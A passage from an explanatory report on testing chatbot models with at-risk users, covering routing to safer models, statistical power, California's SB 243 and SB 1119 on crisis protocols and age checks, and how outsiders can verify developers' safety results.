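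Nock and colleagues' panel wanted researchers to store data without names, but also to keep contact details for emergencies. A developer could do both by having a small crisis team keep the identities separately and giving analysts only group totals. It could also delete the labels after the test. That would limit the harm from mistakes, but making the inference would still be an intrusion.

### Sending at-risk users to a safer model

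Some developers can protect at-risk users by routing sensitive conversations to a model that handles them better. If they do this in both test groups, the test mainly measures the conversations that the router misses.

Suppose the router catches 80% of at-risk users before any harm occurs, and the safer model gives an undesired response to 5% of them. The other 20% stay with either the current model, which fails 10% of them, or the candidate, which fails 15%.

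| | Caught by the router | Missed by the router | All at-risk users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model's group | 5% | 10% | 6% |
| Candidate's group | 5% | 15% | 7% |

The difference shrinks from 5 points to 1, and detecting it would take about 9,500 at-risk users per group instead of 680. This is partly good news, since the candidate does less harm. But the people the router misses may be those who only hint at their distress, and the test would contain few of them. A reassuring result would also apply only to the candidate combined with that router, so the developer would need new evidence if it later changed the router.

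The candidate model can also affect who is routed to the safer model. If a warmer candidate prompted more users to disclose a crisis, more of them would be rerouted. To avoid post-treatment bias, the developer should compare all users by the model they were first assigned, and evaluate the safer model separately.

### Rules for minors and people in crisis

US research regulations generally require a parent's permission before a child joins a study, along with the child's own agreement where possible. Like the Common Rule, they usually don't apply to a private company that tests its own product with its own money. State chatbot laws regulate the product rather than the research. The table gives their status in early December 2026.

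| Rule | Status | Main relevance |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 1, 2026; annual reports begin July 1, 2027 | Crisis protocol for all users |
| California's SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | Signed September 10, 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027, with most duties from July 1, 2027 | Age checks, risk assessments and audits |
| California regulations on determining age | Proposed in May 2026; due by the end of the year | Standard for users whose age an app store can't establish |
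| Colorado's 2026 chatbot law | Enacted; draft regulations published in August 2026 | Age estimation for public conversational AI |

SB 243 covers "companion" chatbots, which it defines, with some exceptions, as any system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. It probably applies to some general assistants. The law requires operators to have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law does not mention live tests or consent to them. ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence* suggests that operators may have to monitor conversations in real time to comply, so here too, protecting users can reduce their privacy.

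SB 243's extra protections for minors applied only when an operator knew that a user was a minor. Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health* notes that the law did not say how to find out. Adam's Law replaces those provisions. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that operators must determine every user's age or give everyone the protections for minors. App operators will mostly rely on an age range supplied by the phone's operating system or app store. Under the proposed regulations, website operators could use facial analysis or government identification, among other methods, but not a user's own statement of age.

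Operators that admit children must also assess the risk to them, including severe psychological harm, before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot. If a live test counts as a release, the developer must complete this assessment before any child talks to the candidate model. If it doesn't, children could take part in the test that informs the assessment.

Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Eichen and Leong, however, write that when the threat is credible and imminent, the operator must either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. OpenAI supported the law and in some cases already notifies parents who have linked their accounts.

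### Who can check the results?

From July 2027, California's SB 243 requires operators to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year, without including personal information. The office will publish the data. The counts will be of little use for comparing models, because one person could receive 50 referrals, and a model that recognized more crises would produce a higher count than one that missed them. The law requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts, but doesn't require operators to report classifier errors or undesired responses.

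A July 2025 California Assembly analysis describes a version of SB 243 with regular outside audits and a public summary of the findings, but the final law includes neither. Adam's Law requires independent audits but keeps the reports confidential, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). Auditors can therefore check a company's compliance, but other researchers can't learn from the reports. The version of the bill that the California Legislature analyzed in May 2026 gave the attorney general until January 1, 2028 to set standards for auditors' independence, create a public system for reporting incidents and establish a process for qualified researchers.

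Until then, outsiders depend mostly on what developers choose to publish. OpenAI announced in August 2025 that GPT-5 had reduced "non-ideal" responses in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o, but it didn't give either model's rate. Its later publications include prevalence estimates, offline scores and results from replayed conversations, but its statements about live tests still lack the counts needed to judge them. In *About Chatbot Psychosis*, Raicu quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who warned that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them.

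Lawsuits may reveal more about internal tests. By February 2026, a California court had combined several mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding, where internal test results could become evidence. But a court sees the records relevant to particular injuries, often years later and partly under seal. A developer could publish the number of at-risk users in each test group, the number of undesired responses and the classifier's error rates for each model without releasing any conversations. Independent clinicians would need confidential access to a random sample of the conversations, including some the classifier had not flagged, to check the labels.
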